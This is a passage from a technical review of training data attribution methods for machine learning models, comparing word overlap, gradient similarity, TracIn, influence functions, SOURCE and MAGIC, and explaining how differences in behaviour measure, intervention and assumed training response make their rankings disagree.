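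Two details of the design limit how far the figures apply to the methods in ordinary use. For word overlap, each document's vector lists its BM25 scores against all the other documents, and the attribution score is the dot product of two such vectors. The score therefore measures whether two documents resemble the same other documents, not whether they share words with each other. For influence functions, the vectors used in CKA contain the inverse Hessian, so their dot products contain it twice, while an influence score contains it once. A high CKA for this method therefore does not describe the scores a user would see.

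The rank correlations are considerably lower than those for BERT, and the results differ most on how much including the Hessian changes the rankings. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found similar rankings with and without the Hessian, but Schoenegger and Roth describe the correlation between gradient-similarity scores and influence functions as negligible. In experiments on image classifiers, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation (tau) of about 0.05 between a one-step response and one computed with the inverse Hessian.

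### What the pairwise test measures

When pairwise accuracy is high but rank correlation is low, Schoenegger and Roth treat the accuracy as a separate kind of agreement. For each query, their test fits one weight to 80% of 2,000 random document pairs and measures accuracy on the rest. The test also counts a reversed ranking as predictable, so the expected accuracy is roughly $(1+|\tau|)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation.

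That relation is linear, so it also holds for averages over queries. Doubling the mean accuracy and subtracting one gives the mean size of tau with its sign ignored:

| Comparison | Pairwise accuracy | Implied mean size of tau |
|---|---|---|
| Adam-adjusted gradients and influence functions, general instructions | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| The same two methods, other four tasks | about 0.67 to 0.76 | about 0.34 to 0.52 |
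| Level consistently exceeded only within families | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Upper limit for most pairs from different families | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Extreme scores can shift the fitted threshold or give the weight the wrong sign. Both errors usually lower accuracy, so the implied values are more likely to be too small than too large.

The first pair of methods is only weakly related by any measure on general instructions, but substantially related on the other four tasks. If the mean tau is still close to zero, positive and negative values must be cancelling out. The pair's accuracy over all five tasks is at most about 0.7, so not every pair reaches 0.75, even within the gradient family.

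A small example shows how the Hessian could cause this. Suppose a model has two parameters and each training document has gradient $L(1,1)$, where $L > 0$ varies between documents. Let the inverse Hessian multiply the first entry by 0.1 and leave the second unchanged. A query with gradient $(2,1)$ gives a dot product of $3L$ and a curvature-corrected score of $1.2L$, so both methods rank the documents from longest gradient to shortest. A query with gradient $(2,-1)$ gives $L$ and $-0.8L$, so the two rankings are opposite. Tau is 1 for the first query and -1 for the second, so its mean is zero, but the pairwise test would be right every time for both.

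Real gradients are less uniform, but a weaker form of this is plausible because Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the same few large-gradient examples can dominate every query's ranking. Schoenegger and Roth's formula for influence functions has a minus sign that their gradient dot products lack, but this difference would not explain the cancellation, because it would reverse the correlation for every query and leave the average just as far from zero.

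Tau could also cancel out across tasks or models, if it is mostly positive in some and mostly negative in others. This is less likely because the groupings are stable, though a single pair among the 66 could change sign without affecting the trees much. The explanation that tau changes sign between queries fits the definitions and the reported accuracies, but it is still an inference.

Schoenegger and Roth also base their claim that the pairwise test captures a separate kind of agreement on the weak correlation, about 0.30, between trees built from pairwise accuracy and trees built from rank correlation. Sign changes would produce the same result, because they pull the mean of tau towards zero without changing its mean magnitude. The 0.30 figure is also hard to interpret because, in the same set of results, trees built from pairwise accuracy correlate with each other at only 0.16 across models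 and tasks, while Schoenegger and Roth report a stability of 0.79 for these trees elsewhere in the paper.

This distinction matters to anyone who wants to replace an attribution method with one that needs less compute. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing the substitute from the same family. High pairwise accuracy alone does not make it safe to rely on the substitute's highest-ranked documents, because if tau is -0.5 for a query, those documents will tend to be ones that the original method ranks low. A user would first have to find out the sign of tau for that query, for instance by computing both scores for a few dozen documents.

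### The top of the list

Schoenegger and Roth also compared the methods' nearest neighbours on the OLMo models. For each pair of methods and each task, they found the document whose five nearest neighbours overlapped most between the methods. For that document, raw gradients and BM25 shared one neighbour out of five on four of the tasks, and two on mathematics. Unrelated methods would overlap about as much, because among a thousand documents, at least one would almost certainly have a shared neighbour by chance.

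In the best case, raw gradients and one of the embedding models shared two to four of their top five documents, which is hard to explain by chance. In one example from the general instruction data, both methods retrieved refusals to answer that were worded almost the same as the query. Gradient and embedding scores can agree closely on the top few documents for some queries, even though their rankings of all 1,000 are almost uncorrelated on average. BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates.

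Word overlap agreed better with influence in a study that used a much larger set of candidates. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents for 100 prompts on six pretrained language models, using each prompt and the model's own response as the query. They compared ordinary BM25, which scores word overlap, with EK-FAC influence functions, ranked by absolute score. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the two methods shared only 11% of their top 100 documents, though chance would give 0.1%.

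Gradients without the Hessian shared only 1% of their top 100 with BM25. Anders and colleagues conclude that better influence estimates agree more with word overlap. But their comparison does not include retraining, so it cannot show that the extra agreement comes from greater accuracy. Using absolute scores may also have raised the agreement.

Agreement between the two methods varied around this average, from almost complete for some queries to none for others. For a prompt about a cat's favourite activity, both ranked the same document first, and 17 of BM25's top 20 were in the top 100 by influence. For a prompt about opening locked doors, BM25's third-ranked document was an irrelevant one about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, which influence functions ranked 9,772nd.

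Computing the influence scores took about an hour per prompt on 16 graphics cards, so Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to draw up a shortlist and influence functions to reorder it. But in their own results, only 28% of the top 100 documents by influence were among BM25's top 1,000. A shortlist of that length would therefore drop the other 72% before influence functions could score them. Of BM25's top 100, 34% were among the top 1,000 by influence.

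### The same gradients with a different query

The last comparison concerns models that become harmful after fine-tuning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used four data sets, each half benign and half harmful, with material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They looked for the examples that made the model behave in an "evil" way on unrelated questions, and compared four methods:

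- Influence functions explain the loss on a particular answer.
- Concept Influence replaces that loss with the activation of a direction inside the model that represents the trait, and keeps the inverse Hessian.
- Projection Difference measures how much further a training answer points in that direction than the model's own answer does.
- Vector Filter measures only how far the training answer points in it.

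The three methods based on the trait direction generally correlated more with one another than Projection Difference and Vector Filter did with influence functions. Concept Influence correlated with influence functions at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four data sets. Kowal and colleagues interpret the two groups as measuring different notions of influence.

Two methods with a correlation of that size can still agree on which half of the data is harmful, which is the question that matters most here. If each method ranked a random harmful example above a random benign one 86.5% of the time, and their rankings were otherwise unrelated, their Spearman correlation would be 0.40. When Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained, the harmful behaviour fell with both methods, though more with Concept Influence.

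Concept Influence and influence functions use the same training gradients and the same curvature estimate. Both compare the training gradients with the gradient of a behaviour, and they differ only in which behaviour they use. That difference alone lowered the correlation between their rankings from 1 to about 0.4.

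## Methods that answer different questions

Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions would rank the same documents differently even if both calculations were exact, because they explain different behaviours. Li and colleagues build a general framework on this point. In their view, a training example has no definite influence on a query until someone has settled three things:

- the behaviour measure $B$, such as the loss on the query;
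- the intervention, which is the imagined change to the training data, such as removing the example or giving it slightly more weight;
- the training response, which is the way in which the model then changes, for instance through a single gradient step or through retraining from scratch.

The three choices together form a specification $S$. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the trained model and $\theta'_k$ for the parameters after an intervention on example $z_k$, the influence is

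$$I_S(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[B(q;\theta'_k)-B(q;\theta)\bigr],$$

where the expectation averages over any randomness in training.

Suppose a language model gives the wrong date for a treaty, and fifty of its training documents contain that date. Retraining without one of them would probably change very little, because the other forty-nine remain. One more gradient step on that same document might make the wrong date much more likely. The document could rank low when ranked by the effect of removing it and high when ranked by the effect of an extra gradient step, and both rankings would be correct.

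Two methods have a specification mismatch when they are meant to estimate different quantities. Both rankings may then be exact, so a low correlation between them is not evidence against either method. Approximation error is the gap between a method's score and the exact value of the quantity it is meant to estimate. If two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity but rank the examples differently, at least one of them has approximation error, though comparing the rankings does not show which.

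Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They divide the difference between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. They call only two of these "errors". The other three are "gaps", because they separate exact solutions to different problems. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) also separates the target from the approximation used to estimate it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) applies the same rule to tools that score a model's input features: disagreement is informative only between methods that compute the same quantity.

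### The main methods by specification

The first five rows below follow Li and colleagues. The others apply their scheme to the definitions of further methods.

| Method | Behaviour measure | Intervention | Training response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | Output of a linear readout on the query | Add an artificial loss without a label | One gradient step |
| Gradient dot product | Loss on the query | Add weight to the example | One gradient step |
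| TracIn | Loss on the query | Add weight to the example | Steps summed over checkpoints |
| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Add an infinitesimal weight | Local re-optimisation |
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any | Remove the example | Retraining from scratch |
| Datamodels | Usually a margin | Include or omit the example in random subsets | Retraining from scratch |
| Data Shapley | Any | Add the example to subsets of the data | Retraining from scratch |
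| TRAK | Log-odds of the correct answer | Remove the example | Re-optimisation of a linearised model |
| Concept Influence | Activation of an internal direction | Add an infinitesimal weight | Local re-optimisation |

The table lists only the usual behaviour measures. Influence functions, for example, can estimate effects on a logit instead of the loss by replacing the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the logit. Two studies that both report "influence functions" may therefore have estimated different quantities.

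For gradient methods, Li and colleagues derive a common formula in which the three choices are visible. Let $J_q$ and $J_k$ contain the derivatives of the model's outputs on the query and on the training example with respect to the parameters. Then, to first order,

$$\hat I_S(q,k)=-\,s_B(q)^{\top}\,J_q\,R\,J_k^{\top}\,s_\ell(z_k).$$

The vector $s_B(q)$ describes how the behaviour measure changes with the outputs on the query, and $s_\ell(z_k)$ describes how the training loss changes with the outputs on the example. The matrix $R$ represents the training response, which is the learning rate times the identity matrix for one gradient step and the inverse Hessian for local re-optimisation.

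The formula above applies to adding weight to an example. Removing an example subtracts a fixed amount of weight, so it produces the same ranking after the sign is corrected, as long as the change is small enough for the first-order formula to hold.

An intervention can also alter an example's content. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which training examples to rewrite in order to change how readily a model declines questions that have no answer. The first selects examples whose internal representations point most strongly towards declining. Rewriting these examples to oppose the behaviour had a large effect, but rewriting them to support it had little, presumably because most of them supported it already. The second method, influence functions, selected better targets overall. The most important examples for one kind of edit may therefore be poor choices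 for another.

### Why similarity scores ignore the label

Hidden-state similarity involves no training, so it is not obvious that it has a specification at all. Li and colleagues construct one. They take a linear readout $f_w(x)=w^{\top}h(x)$ on top of the model's frozen hidden states and give each training example the artificial loss $-f_w(x_k)$. One gradient step on this loss changes the weights from $w$ to $w+\eta\,h(x_k)$, and the readout on the query changes by

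$$\eta\,h(q)^{\top}h(x_k).$$

This is the similarity score times a constant. The calculation doesn't use the training example's label, because the artificial loss always pushes the readout upwards.

Real training moves the readout up or down depending on the label. In a logistic classifier with labels 0 and 1, a step on example $x_k$ changes the weights by $\eta\,(y_k-p_k)\,h(x_k)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $y_k$ is the label and $p_k$ is the predicted probability of label 1. If the dot product with the query is 4, the learning rate is 0.1 and $p_k$ is 0.7, a step on the real loss raises the query's readout by 0.12 when the label is 1 and lowers it by 0.28 when the label is 0. A step on the artificial loss raises it by 0.4 whatever the label, so a similarity method gives a mislabelled example the same score as a correctly labelled copy.

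The construction clarifies what similarity measures, but it does not show that similarity estimates a training effect well, because it works for any score that is a dot product of two vectors. BM25 is such a score, so by the same argument it would be the exact influence on a word-count model, even though nobody has trained that model.

### When two behaviour measures must give the same ranking

Li and colleagues prove that if one behaviour measure is a strictly increasing function of another, the two give identical exact rankings for every query. All the candidates are compared with the same trained model, so subtracting its value does not affect their order. The ranking therefore depends only on the values of $B$ after each intervention, and a strictly increasing function preserves the order of those values.

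For example, suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.9 after removing example A, 0.7 after removing B and 0.4 after removing C. The log-odds are then 2.20, 0.85 and -0.41, and the losses are 0.11, 0.36 and 0.92. By all three measures, removing C does the most damage. The loss rises as the probability falls, so its sign has to be reversed before the rankings are compared.

The result holds for only one query at a time, so adding up losses over several queries can give a different order from adding up probabilities. It can also fail when influence is an average over random training runs. For example, if the probability without A is 0.5 in every run, and the probability without B is 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.2 in the other half, then removing A gives the lower average probability (0.50 against 0.55), but removing B gives the higher average loss (0.86 against 0.69).

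Replacing a query's measured output with an increasing function of it doesn't change the ranking of gradient scores computed on a single checkpoint, because the chain rule multiplies all of that query's scores by the same positive number. TracIn adds scores from several checkpoints, and that number can differ between checkpoints, so its ranking may change.

When there are several labels, the correct label's logit can rise while the loss gets worse, as happens if an update raises that logit by 1 and all the others by 2. The hard margin, which subtracts the largest incorrect label's logit from the correct one, tracks the loss more closely but leaves out the other incorrect labels. The soft margin, or log-odds, includes all of them and is an exact function of the loss.

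### A model for which the exact answers are known

To measure mismatch without approximation error, Li and colleagues needed a model whose response to each intervention they could compute almost exactly. They chose logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added a penalty on large weights, which gives the training loss a single minimum, so the result of retraining does not depend on the starting point or the order of the data. They trained until the gradient was nearly zero.

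Each run used 20,000 training examples, 1,000 queries and 1,000 candidates. The researchers changed one part of the specification at a time, computed Kendall's tau for each query and averaged the values across queries. They then repeated the experiment with three different samples of the data.

| What changes | Comparison | Kendall's tau | Top-5% overlap | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
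| | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% | 82% |
| | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% | 57% |
| Intervention | Removal and added weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 94% | 78% |
| | Removal and added weight of 0.0001 | 0.964 | 90% | 78% |
| | Removal and added weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | 79% | 78% |
| | Removal and added weight of 0.01 | 0.842 | 68% | 76% |
| | Removal and added weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 59% | 75% |
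| Training response | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% | 99% |
| | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 38% | 52% |

The largest difference comes from the training response. One gradient step and local re-optimisation give almost unrelated rankings, because re-optimisation accounts for the curvature of the loss. The inverse-Hessian score in that row includes damping, so it approximates the exact re-optimisation response. But damping usually brings this score closer to the one-step score, so it probably does not explain the low correlation.

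The weights in the intervention rows cover a very wide range. If the training loss is the average over all 20,000 examples, each example normally has a weight of 0.00005. Adding a weight of 0.00001 is then equivalent to adding a fifth of a copy of the example, and adding 0.1 is equivalent to adding 2,000 copies. When the change in weight is about the size of a single removal, removing and upweighting give nearly the same ranking.

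Replacing the loss with the hard margin gives about the same tau as replacing removal with the heaviest upweighting, but the top 5% of the list changes by only 7% in the first case and by 41% in the second. This is probably because the most influential examples respond least proportionately to a large change. Once a model has seen many copies of an example it used to get wrong, further copies have less and less effect.

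Removal and the lightest upweighting order 99% of pairs the same way but agree on only 78% of the signs. A constant shift in all the scores would change some signs without changing the order. Such a shift could arise if the loss after a removal is averaged over the remaining 19,999 examples. Each of them would then count slightly more relative to the penalty on large weights, which would move the model by nearly the same amount whichever example was removed. This explanation is an inference from the formulas.

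### How approximation error grows

Li and colleagues then fixed the specification and compared approximate scores with exact ones. For one-step updates, they compared the first-order formula with the actual change in behaviour at learning rates from 0.01 to 1. When they measured behaviour by the loss or the hard margin, agreement fell as the learning rate increased. Agreement stayed high for the logit, which in logistic regression is a linear function of the weights, so the first-order formula is exact.

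A small example shows why a larger step can change the order. Suppose a step of size $\eta$ on example A changes the query's loss by $-3\eta+10\eta^2$, and a step on B changes it by $-2\eta+\eta^2$. The first-order scores are $-3\eta$ and $-2\eta$, which rank A first at every step size. This ranking is correct at $\eta=0.01$, where the loss falls by 0.029 for A and 0.020 for B. It is wrong at $\eta=0.2$, where the loss falls by 0.20 for A and 0.36 for B.

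For local re-optimisation, they compared the inverse-Hessian score with the exact result of adding weights from 0.00001 to 0.1. Agreement again fell as the added weight grew, because the new minimum was further from the point where they computed the score.

This second test is almost the same as the comparison between removal and added weight, because removing one example in 20,000 is such a small change that the removal ranking should nearly match the inverse-Hessian ranking. Comparing either ranking with the one from an added weight of 0.1 should therefore give similar values of tau. The disagreement is mismatch if the goal was to estimate the effect of removal and approximation error if the goal was to estimate the effect of the heavy upweighting, so the two lists of scores aren't enough to determine which it is.

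### The check on a neural network

Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, using 500 queries and 500 candidates. Several results were similar to those on FashionMNIST. Tau between the loss and the other behaviour measures was 1.000 for the soft margin, 0.944 for the hard margin and 0.501 for the logit. Tau was 0.970 between one step and five steps, but only 0.058 between one step and the inverse Hessian.

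Removal and upweighting gave very different results. The tau between them was -0.052 with an added weight of 0.001 and 0.060 with a weight of 0.1. Their top 5% overlapped by about 10%, twice the chance level, and their signs agreed in only 5% of cases at the smaller weight and 11% at the larger.

The scores for removing an example and for adding weight to it agree in sign only 5% of the time, whereas unrelated scores with balanced signs would agree about half the time. This makes it doubtful that the two changes have unrelated effects in a neural network.

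A more plausible explanation is that the original network had not finished training, though Li and colleagues do not test this. They trained it for 50 passes through the data, then re-optimised it each time they removed or upweighted an example. If the original network had not reached a minimum, every re-optimised model would improve further, whichever example was changed. Bae and colleagues describe this problem in networks that have not converged, where much of the change after leave-one-out retraining comes from training for longer.

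Suppose further training lowers a query's loss by 0.050, and removing a helpful example or giving it more weight changes that drop by 0.001. The loss then falls by 0.049 when the example is removed and by 0.051 when it gains weight. Comparing the two results requires reversing the sign for removal, so these nearly equal changes become scores of 0.049 and −0.051.

The drift can explain why tau is close to zero only if it varies between candidates by more than the effect of the examples themselves. A drift that was equal for all candidates would not change their order. The drift could vary this much if the optimiser takes a slightly different path, or stops at a slightly different point, after each intervention.

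Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, use a control that would help settle the matter. They train the finished model further twice, once without the example and once on the full data, and subtract one result from the other. On some data sets this still left a bias, so in their main results they subtract the average over all the leave-one-out models instead of the full-data result. They also average over 100 random orders of the data. On CIFAR-10, subtraction would correct the signs if the drift is shared. The ranking would recover only if the differences between individual runs also averaged out or disappeared with longer optimisation. Li and colleagues report no such control, so the near-zero correlation is weak evidence that the two interventions have different exact rankings.

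### The case for plain error

Even if the methods do answer different questions, much of their disagreement could still be ordinary inaccuracy. The best evidence for this comes from Wei and colleagues, who compared up to eight gradient methods with a single target, the effect of leaving an example out during further training. Some of the methods matched the target well on tabular data. The match was much poorer on CIFAR-10 and on film reviews classified by BERT, where Wei and colleagues concede that the scores are perhaps not similar to the target at all.

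Some of that gap comes from noise in the target, since averaging over more runs improved the match. Some of it also fits the mismatch account. The gradient dot product did best after a little further training and then got worse, while influence functions such as LiSSA held steady or improved but never reached the gradient dot product's peak. The amount of further training is part of the training response, so no single amount suits both methods. But neither the noise nor the mismatch explains why every method did so poorly on images and text.

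*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) gives a different argument against the label "mismatch". Methods that follow the training run usually assume plain gradient descent, even when the model was trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates. Li and colleagues' scheme classes this as a different training response. The 2026 paper counts it as an error, because the aim was to describe the run that actually took place, and reports that correcting it makes the scores considerably more accurate. "Error" seems the better description when the target is known in advance, because calling the result an exact answer to another question would excuse a fault that can be fixed.

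Bae and colleagues compared influence functions with retraining from scratch on five small networks and found Spearman correlations between -0.08 and 0.12. They then defined a more restricted training response, which keeps the model's parameters and other predictions close to their trained values, and the correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.99. This is good evidence that influence functions estimate a well-defined quantity. But Wei and colleagues point out that Bae and colleagues designed this response to be close to influence functions. The better match is useful only to someone who wants to know the effect of such a restricted change.

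### What carries over to large models

The FashionMNIST experiment shows that exact rankings can be almost uncorrelated, so a low correlation between two methods on a large model does not by itself prove that either is inaccurate. The result about increasing functions holds for models of any size, within the limits above.

The size of the effect does not carry over to large language models. The FashionMNIST classifier has fewer than 8,000 parameters and a single minimum, while large language models have billions of parameters and are usually not trained to a minimum. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) therefore interprets its scores as estimates of the restricted response that Bae and colleagues defined. The effect also varies in size among smaller models. On BERT, for example, the gradient dot product and influence functions gave similar rankings.

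Working out how much of a disagreement comes from mismatched specifications and how much comes from error requires the exact ranking under at least one of the two specifications, which is rarely available for a large language model. Schoenegger and Roth found a negligible correlation between gradient similarity and influence functions. The two methods' different specifications are enough in principle to explain this result, but how much they actually explain is unknown.

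## What each method assumes about how the model learns

In the FashionMNIST experiment by Li and colleagues, changing only the assumed training response made two rankings almost unrelated (tau 0.043). A two-parameter model is enough to show how the assumed response can change which example ranks first.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its training loss curves sharply along the first (curvature 10) and gently along the second (curvature 0.1). The query's gradient is (1, 1), so its loss is equally sensitive to both parameters. Training example A has gradient (2, 0.1) and acts almost entirely on the first parameter. Example B has gradient (0.5, 0.5) and acts on both equally. The scores below omit the common minus sign, so a higher score means a more helpful example.

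### A single step and a sum of steps

The gradient dot product assumes that the model takes one step on the example and then stops. It scores A at 2.1 and B at 1.0, so A ranks first. Curvature does not affect the scores, because no later step undoes any of the change.

TracIn adds up such steps over the saved checkpoints. If the gradients stay the same over 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.05, A's total is 105 and B's is 50. In a real network the gradients change during training, so TracIn's ranking can differ from that of the final dot product. TracIn still counts the effect of every step at full size, no matter how much training follows.

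In reality, later steps cancel part of that effect. Suppose A has slightly more weight throughout the run. Each step then moves the parameters a little further along A's gradient than in the original run. Once the parameters have shifted, the gradients of the other training examples change too, and the next step moves the parameters partly back. With a step size of 0.05, each step cancels half of the accumulated shift in the steep parameter (0.05 × 10) but only 0.5% of the shift in the flat one (0.05 × 0.1). For a direction with curvature $h$ and a step size $\eta$, the shift that remains after $T$ steps, per unit of gradient, is

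$$r_T(h)=\eta\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta h)^k=\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}.$$

After 1,000 steps, this gives A a score of 1.19 and B a score of 5.02, the reverse of TracIn's order. A's large push on the steep parameter has mostly disappeared, while B's smaller push on the flat parameter has accumulated.

HYDRA, another method that follows the training run, also omits this cancellation because it treats the Hessian as zero. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that approximating the Hessian accurately is important for good attribution. They add that it is unclear how TracIn relates to the effect of removing data, although earlier studies found TracIn useful for detecting mislabelled examples and choosing fine-tuning data.

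### Re-optimisation to a single minimum

Influence functions assume that training continues until the model reaches its new minimum. As $T$ grows, $r_T(h)$ approaches $1/h$, which is the inverse Hessian for a single direction. In this limit, A scores 2/10 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.2 and B scores 0.5/10 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.05, so B ranks first.

The calculation requires a unique minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has such a minimum, but neural networks generally don't, because many parameter settings can fit the training data equally well. Along a direction with zero curvature, the formula for $T$ steps gives $\eta T$, which grows as training continues, while the influence function divides by zero.

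### Damping and training length

Damping avoids the division by zero by replacing $1/h$ with $1/(h+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. It also changes the ranking. In the example, B ranks first when $\lambda$ is below 3.5, and A ranks first when it is above 3.5. Training length also affects the ranking. Under gradient descent, the order flips between steps 7 and 8.

| Assumed response | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
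|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 2.1 | 1.0 | A |
| Gradient descent, 1 step | 0.105 | 0.050 | A |
| Gradient descent, 7 steps | 0.233 | 0.222 | A |
| Gradient descent, 8 steps | 0.239 | 0.246 | B |
| Gradient descent, 100 steps | 0.59 | 2.02 | B |
| Inverse Hessian, no damping | 1.2 | 5.05 | B |
| Inverse Hessian, damping 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | B |
| Inverse Hessian, damping 10 | 0.110 | 0.075 | A |
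| Inverse Hessian, damping 100 | 0.019 | 0.010 | A |

The gradient dot product and the undamped influence function are therefore the two ends of one scale, and more damping or shorter training moves a method towards the dot product. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026), which uses influence functions to choose examples for steering a language model's activations, also notes that the score reduces to plain gradient similarity as damping grows without bound.

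Bae, Lin and colleagues derive a rule that links damping to training length. After $K$ steps of size $\eta$, the response looks roughly like that of an influence function with damping

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\eta K}.$$

By this rule, a damping of 3.5 corresponds to 5.7 steps in the example. The true crossing is between 7 and 8 steps, so the rule is a reasonable but inexact guide.

The effect of a damping value $\lambda$ depends on the curvatures it is added to. If $\lambda$ is much larger than all of them, every direction counts about equally and the ranking is close to that of the dot product. If it is much smaller than all of them, it changes almost nothing. Between these extremes, it barely affects the high-curvature directions and limits the weight of the low-curvature ones. Multiplying the training loss by 100, for instance by summing over 100 examples instead of averaging, also multiplies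 the curvatures by 100, so the same $\lambda$ can be heavy damping in one study and negligible in another.

### A response that stays close to the current model

Damping has a second reading, as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. The five parts into which Bae and colleagues divide the difference between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining include this penalty:

- The warm-start gap arises because retraining from the original starting point can lead to a different minimum than continuing from the trained parameters.
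- The proximity gap comes from the penalty, which ordinary retraining does not have.
- The non-convergence gap is the effect of training for longer when the original training stopped before the minimum.
- Linearisation error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
- Solver error comes from computing the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient only approximately.

The restricted training response that Bae and colleagues defined, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), treats the three gaps as part of the question. For the removal of example $z_i$ from a model with parameters $\theta$, it finds the new parameters

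$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\vartheta}\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_j(\vartheta,\theta)-\frac1n\,\ell(z_i;\vartheta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\vartheta-\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The term $D_j$, a Bregman divergence, grows as the prediction on training example $j$ moves away from the trained model's prediction. For classifiers, this amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the original labels. The middle term raises the loss on the removed example, and the last term keeps the parameters near their trained values. Without the middle term, the trained model would minimize the objective, even if its training stopped early.

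In the two-parameter example, the PBRF gives exactly the damped inverse-Hessian scores. With the damping of 0.001 that Bae and colleagues used, B scores higher, at 5.00 to 1.19.

Bae and colleagues measured each of the five parts by how much it changed the model's outputs on the training data. For logistic regression, all five were small. For the neural networks, the three gaps were larger than the two errors, usually by at least ten times. In a two-layer transformer language model trained for ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest part.

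Retraining that continued from the trained parameters still did not agree well with influence functions. On the same five networks, trained on handwritten digits, the Spearman correlations between the two were 0.35, 0.25, 0.58, -0.51 and 0.09, each lower than the same network's correlation for the PBRF. Each experiment removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so correlations between about -0.45 and 0.45 are hard to distinguish from zero, but the contrast with the PBRF is too large and consistent to be chance.

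In another experiment, more damping reduced both linearisation error and solver error but widened the proximity gap. With more damping, the influence function therefore estimates a response more accurately, but that response is further from the result of ordinary retraining. Tuning damping only to make the computation stable also changes which response is estimated.

### Following the training run

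Unrolled methods follow the steps that training actually took instead of searching for a minimum. They can therefore account for when the model saw an example, which an influence function cannot. Suppose we give examples A and B extra weight only during the first seven steps, after which A scores 0.233 and B scores 0.222. One more step on other data halves the shift in the steep parameter and barely changes the shift in the flat one. A then scores 0.134 and B scores 0.196, so B now ranks above A even though that step used neither example.

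Exact unrolling has to store or recompute every intermediate state. When Bae, Lin and colleagues wrote their paper in 2024, the largest model to which they knew of anyone applying it had about 300,000 parameters. Their own method, SOURCE, avoids most of that work by dividing the run into a few segments. Within a segment of $K$ steps, it treats the average gradient and the Hessian as constant, which gives the response

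$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K h}}{h}$$

in a direction with curvature $h$. Each later segment multiplies the shift left by earlier ones by its own factor $e^{-\eta K h}$, which is close to zero in steep directions and close to one in flat ones.

Bae, Lin and colleagues tested SOURCE with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the outputs a method predicts for models trained on random subsets of the data and those models' actual outputs. They drew 100 random halves of each training set and retrained at least five times on each half. When every method used checkpoints from a single training run, SOURCE scored higher than TracIn, TRAK, hidden-state similarity and influence functions on every task. When the methods averaged over ten runs, SOURCE still scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10.

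SOURCE's advantage was clearest for models stopped after three epochs and models trained on one data set and then another, two settings that break the assumptions of influence functions. In both, SOURCE with one training run typically beat the other methods with ten. SOURCE and the influence functions used the same type of Hessian approximation in these tests, so this is good evidence that part of the mismatch between influence functions and retraining comes from what influence functions assume about how training responds to changes in the data.

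SOURCE takes more compute than influence functions, in proportion to the number of checkpoints it uses, which was at most six in these tests. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes about three times as much compute as influence functions when there are three segments. The largest model in the experiments was a version of GPT-2 with 120 million parameters.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight of each training example. It differentiates through the entire training run, without dividing the run into segments or assuming a Hessian. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the result applies to one particular trained model, whereas SOURCE estimates an average effect over different orders of the data.

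The derivative alone doesn't establish the effect of large changes, so Ilyas and Engstrom tested its predictions by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining with the same initial parameters and data order. On an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the losses MAGIC predicted had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance.

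MAGIC's predictions match retraining far better than those of any other method in this section, but the comparison favours MAGIC. TRAK, for example, estimates the average result over many training runs, which cannot predict the peculiarities of a single run, so part of its low score reflects this different target. Removing a random 1% also averages over many examples, so a correlation of 0.97 does not prove that MAGIC ranks individual examples equally well.

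MAGIC also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard procedures do not respond this way, but that one can often build a smooth counterpart. MAGIC's estimates then describe the modified procedure.

The main drawback is that every query requires a backward pass through the entire run, although *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one such pass gives predictions for every possible subset of the training data. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), MAGIC also carries one quantity through all the steps without rescaling it, and this quantity overflows over a full run. Negative curvature could cause such growth. With a curvature of -1 and a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies a shift by 1.05, so the shift grows by a factor of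 about $10^{21}$ after 1,000 steps.

### Further training of the final model

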